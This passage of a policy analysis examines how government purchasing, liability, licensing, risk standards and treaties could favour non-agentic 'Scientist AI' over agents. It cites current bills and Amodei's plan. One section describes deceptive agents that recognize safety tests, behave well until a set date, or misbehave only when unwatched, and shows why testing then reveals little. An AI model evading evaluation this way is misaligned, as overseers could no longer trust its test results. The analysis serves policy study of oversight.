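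Autonomous systems would then have a dedicated buyer inside the largest military in the world. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for such systems, 67 times the value of Anthropic's contract. Most of that was for drones and other vehicles, and the software that steers a cheap drone has little in common with an agent that negotiates contracts or writes code. The command is therefore stronger evidence of what the military wants than of how frontier developers will make money.

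The military could also be an early customer for the predictor, as Bengio has accepted. Before a drone fires, a commander might want an independent estimate of the chance that the target is a school bus. But the new command's stated mission is to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, so a guardrail that adds cost or delay to each decision would have to be useful enough to justify it.

### From funding research to buying the result

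LawZero described Canada and Germany's commitment of up to C$300 million as funding to develop a new form of advanced AI, and neither government appears to have promised to buy the result. A government that funds research pays even if the method fails, whereas under an advance purchase commitment it would pay only if the method succeeded. A purchase commitment would suit a frontier developer with billions to spare better than LawZero, which has no shareholders to cover its costs until the government pays.

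Few people seem to have considered government purchasing as a way to promote Scientist AI, perhaps partly because there is nothing to buy yet. Bengio and colleagues did not include it among the remedies they listed in 2025, and no one else appears to have made a detailed proposal for governments to buy non-agentic AI.

Canada and Germany would be natural first customers once LawZero has a product, since they will have paid for much of the work and would want to see it used. Their orders would be too small to change OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans directly, but even a trial could supply the evidence that insurers and companies lack. For example, if ordinary agents in a government office make one harmful mistake in every 1,000 tasks and a guardrail halves that rate, the office could expect about 5 mistakes in 10,000 tasks with the guardrail and 10 in 10,000 without it, a difference that might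 easily be due to chance. With 100,000 tasks in each group, it could expect about 50 mistakes with the guardrail and 100 without it, a difference that would be very hard to attribute to chance.

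## What regulation would have to require and what current proposals require

Lawsuits and purchasing rules leave a developer free to build agents if it accepts the cost. Regulation could prohibit this, but none of the main laws and bills as of December 2026 would do so outright. They mostly require developers to test their models, report accidents and sometimes wait for permission, and a company could do all of that and still sell agents.

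### A ban on some agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a Science article that Bengio coauthored, proposes the most direct rule. It covers long-term planning agents, which prefer whichever plan they expect to serve their goal best over a long period. Governments would forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. The article also proposes mandatory reporting, so that regulators would know who was getting close to the limit.

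They prefer a ban to testing because they think tests are unlikely to reveal that a very capable agent is dangerous. Suppose a regulator sees a 10 percent chance that a new agent is deceptive. An honest agent always passes the safety tests, and a deceptive one passes with probability a. Once the agent has passed,

P(deceptive | pass) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9).

If the tests catch nine deceptive agents in ten, a is 0.1 and the probability falls to 1.1 percent. If a deceptive agent usually recognizes a test and behaves well until it is over, a might be 0.95, and the probability would fall only to 9.5 percent, so the regulator would have learned almost nothing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a particular date, or misbehave only when nobody is watching.

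Under this mandate, weaker agents would remain legal, so companies would have a strong incentive to build agents just below the limit.

The ban could also conflict with Bengio's current plans. The level-three agent that LawZero hopes to build chooses actions by how likely they are to achieve the user's goal. A very capable version that worked for months at a time would seem to be a long-term planning agent too, so legislators who copied the 2024 proposal might ban it unless they exempted agents with a strong enough safety case.

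The ban would be hard to draft because a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A law that covered only the trained model would miss software that someone later connected to it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes basing the rules on how autonomously a system operates. Those rules would exempt a predictor that only answered questions but cover it once a laboratory let it run robots. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead discusses controlling when developers may build AI above a specified capability level. Under that approach, a superhuman predictor could be delayed as long as a superhuman agent.

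### Approval before release

A government could also allow any design but require companies to get approval before releasing a model. This might burden agents more than predictors, because agents are harder to test. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 10 steps can take about 10 trillion different paths, and evaluators can try very few of them. They could score a predictor's answers one at a time against known facts. But evaluators have years of experience with ordinary models and none with LawZero's, so approval might take longer for the first predictor than for another agent of a familiar design.

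A company earns nothing from a model while its release is delayed. Suppose the company with $10 billion a year in agent sales releases four models a year, and each one raises its annual sales by $1 billion. If a guardrail shortened each review from 90 days to 30, the company would gain about $160 million in sales per release, or roughly $660 million a year, which would more than pay for the hypothetical $500 million guardrail. A fast track like this could make level two profitable without requiring it, but no current proposal appears to include one.

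### A risk standard

A risk standard sets how much danger is acceptable and leaves the design to the company. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October came close to such a standard. It would have let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The bill covered only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A predictor would be much less likely than an agent to escape, but it might contain just as much knowledge about biological weapons.

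Much depends on whether the government or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, most agents will probably pass. Bengio wants developers to show that their systems are safe, which is much harder with tests alone. A developer that runs n independent tests without a failure can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, it would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the agent would have to behave the same way outside the tests.

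A strict standard could therefore keep the most capable agents off the market without mentioning agents. Scientist AI might meet the standard more easily, because its developer could offer a mathematical argument as well as test results. But nobody can calculate the two numbers in LawZero's theorem, so the regulator would still have to rely on experts' judgment.

Bengio expects a proven safe method to make such a standard easier to pass, but he told 80,000 Hours that governments would still need the standard for companies that ignored the method. Similarly, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation was necessary to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

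Without a working non-agentic alternative, a strict standard might leave companies with no advanced product to sell, so legislators will hesitate to pass it. But a weak standard gives companies little reason to pay for developing the alternative. Legislators could address both problems by passing a strict standard that takes effect a few years later.

### What the laws and bills require

The table compares the main rules and proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three proposals from Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

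| Rule or proposal | Status | Main requirement | Does it treat agents differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks | Slightly: autonomy can help bring a model under the strictest duties |
| US early-access framework | In force, but voluntary | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Undergo outside evaluation | Apparently not |
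| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before release | Apparently not |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet safety standards set by the government | Indirectly |
| Amodei's plan | Essay | Assess risks, admit evaluators and slow AI-led research | Indirectly |

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk," which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training the 10-billion-parameter model that LawZero might build as an experiment would take about one-eightieth of that, but training a full-size predictor would exceed it. The predictor's developer would have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, just as it would for an agent.

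The Act leaves some room to treat agentic and non-agentic models differently. When the European Commission decides whether to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, it can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model's characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. LawZero could try this, though the argument might fail if people could misuse its predictor to learn how to make a toxin.

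The fines are too small to change much by themselves. They can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, less than the hypothetical guardrail would cost each year. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, which would hurt the company far more.

In the United States, the June executive order that set up the early-access framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic that month showed that the government could get a model withdrawn anyway. LawAI, a legal research organization, objects to governing frontier AI through powers not designed for it and without due process for the company. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials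 would not disclose the framework's details. Companies therefore can't plan around any easier treatment it might give non-agentic models.

Hashim and colleagues note that the White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such requirements apply to a company whether or not its model is agentic.

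The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would give companies little reason to change their designs. The MONITOR bill would require a license for each advanced model, and its effect on agents would depend on how strict the reviewers were. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organizations. If those organizations competed for developers' business, a developer might choose one that was lenient toward agents.

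The SAFE AI draft would do the most for non-agentic AI, although its sponsors' and reporters' accounts of it don't mention such systems by name. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a predictor takes no actions. It would also let the government require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." According to Hashim and colleagues, regulators could use this power and the bill's limits on capability growth to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would give companies a reason to use a predictor as an adviser to human researchers. However, the limits on capability growth could also slow the predictor's development.

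Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the tests would cover agents that companies never release.

The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay might suit LawZero, which could have a guardrail to offer by the time the standards applied.

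The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and would include civil penalties and a federal minimum standard for state laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January and could pass a bill, but the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

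Even outside advocates have concentrated on standards. In September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, an early LawZero donor, wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by government and for independent audits, but not for any particular design.

### Amodei's legislative plan

Anthropic proposed several versions of a law in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked in June for mandatory tests for four risks, including loss of control and automated research. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted fines tied to global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations.

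In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) saw Anthropic's October draft bill as a retreat. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

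In his November essay, Amodei listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Governments could block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

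The speed limit addresses the use of agents that worries Bengio most, but he would handle it differently. He told 80,000 Hours that companies shouldn't use an untrusted system to design its successor at all, and should set the bar for trust very high. The 90 days would help with a deceptive model only if evaluators detected the deception in that time.

As Amodei outlines it, the wait doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent. Legislators could exempt a predictor that only advised human researchers. A company that had one could then use its best model while its rivals waited up to three months to use their best agents. That would be valuable to companies racing to build AI with AI, and they wouldn't have to give up agents for other work.

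### The case against regulation

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*. He was accusing a leading company of asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The accusation has some merit. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a tenth of a percent of its current revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. The original FRONTIER Act tried to limit this problem by making duties depend on a developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

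Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to a ban on advanced agents, which would take away much of what Anthropic sells, than to rules that Anthropic can easily meet. Safety advocates had a similar suspicion about the October draft, which Hashim thought put the company's business interests first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

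In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense. Resilience might mean banks that can recover from an attack within hours and hospitals that can work without their computers. Such measures would help protect against an agent built abroad or in defiance of a ban, where a rule about design can't help.

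How far resilience can replace regulation depends on how much damage an agent could do before anyone responded. Resilience would work well against many small attacks but poorly against a single irreversible disaster. It also weakens the incentive to adopt safer systems, because if accidents do less harm, companies save less by preventing them and have less reason to buy a guardrail or switch to Scientist AI. Society might still be safer, and resilience can be combined with regulation.

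The concern that regulation will drive AI development abroad applies most to laws that restrict training. A company banned from training agents in one country could train them in another, or lose to a foreign rival that did. Rules on sales are harder to escape. The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A company that earned $2.5 billion a year there would presumably pay $500 million for a guardrail rather than leave the market, though it might install the guardrail only for Europeans. Sales rules also do little about agents that a foreign company keeps for its own use.

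### International agreements

National rules would be easier to pass if other countries adopted them too. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Countries would still have to decide what the framework would require.

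Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). A company could keep all its Paris Call promises without changing how it builds agents. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

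Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help either country respond to an escaped agent, but it doesn't affect what their companies build.

Bengio described a more demanding treaty to 80,000 Hours. It would require countries that develop advanced AI to do so safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He mentioned Scientist AI as one way to meet the safety condition, along with "whatever else we have strong assurances for." So even this treaty would set a risk standard without requiring a particular design.

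Rivals would need to check that others were complying with such a treaty. Bengio thinks changes to software or even to computer chips could make these checks reliable, but says too few researchers are working on them. Checking a model's design would probably be harder than checking a limit on computing power. Inspectors could estimate from outside how much power a data center was using, but to confirm that a model was non-agentic they would need to know what its training had rewarded.
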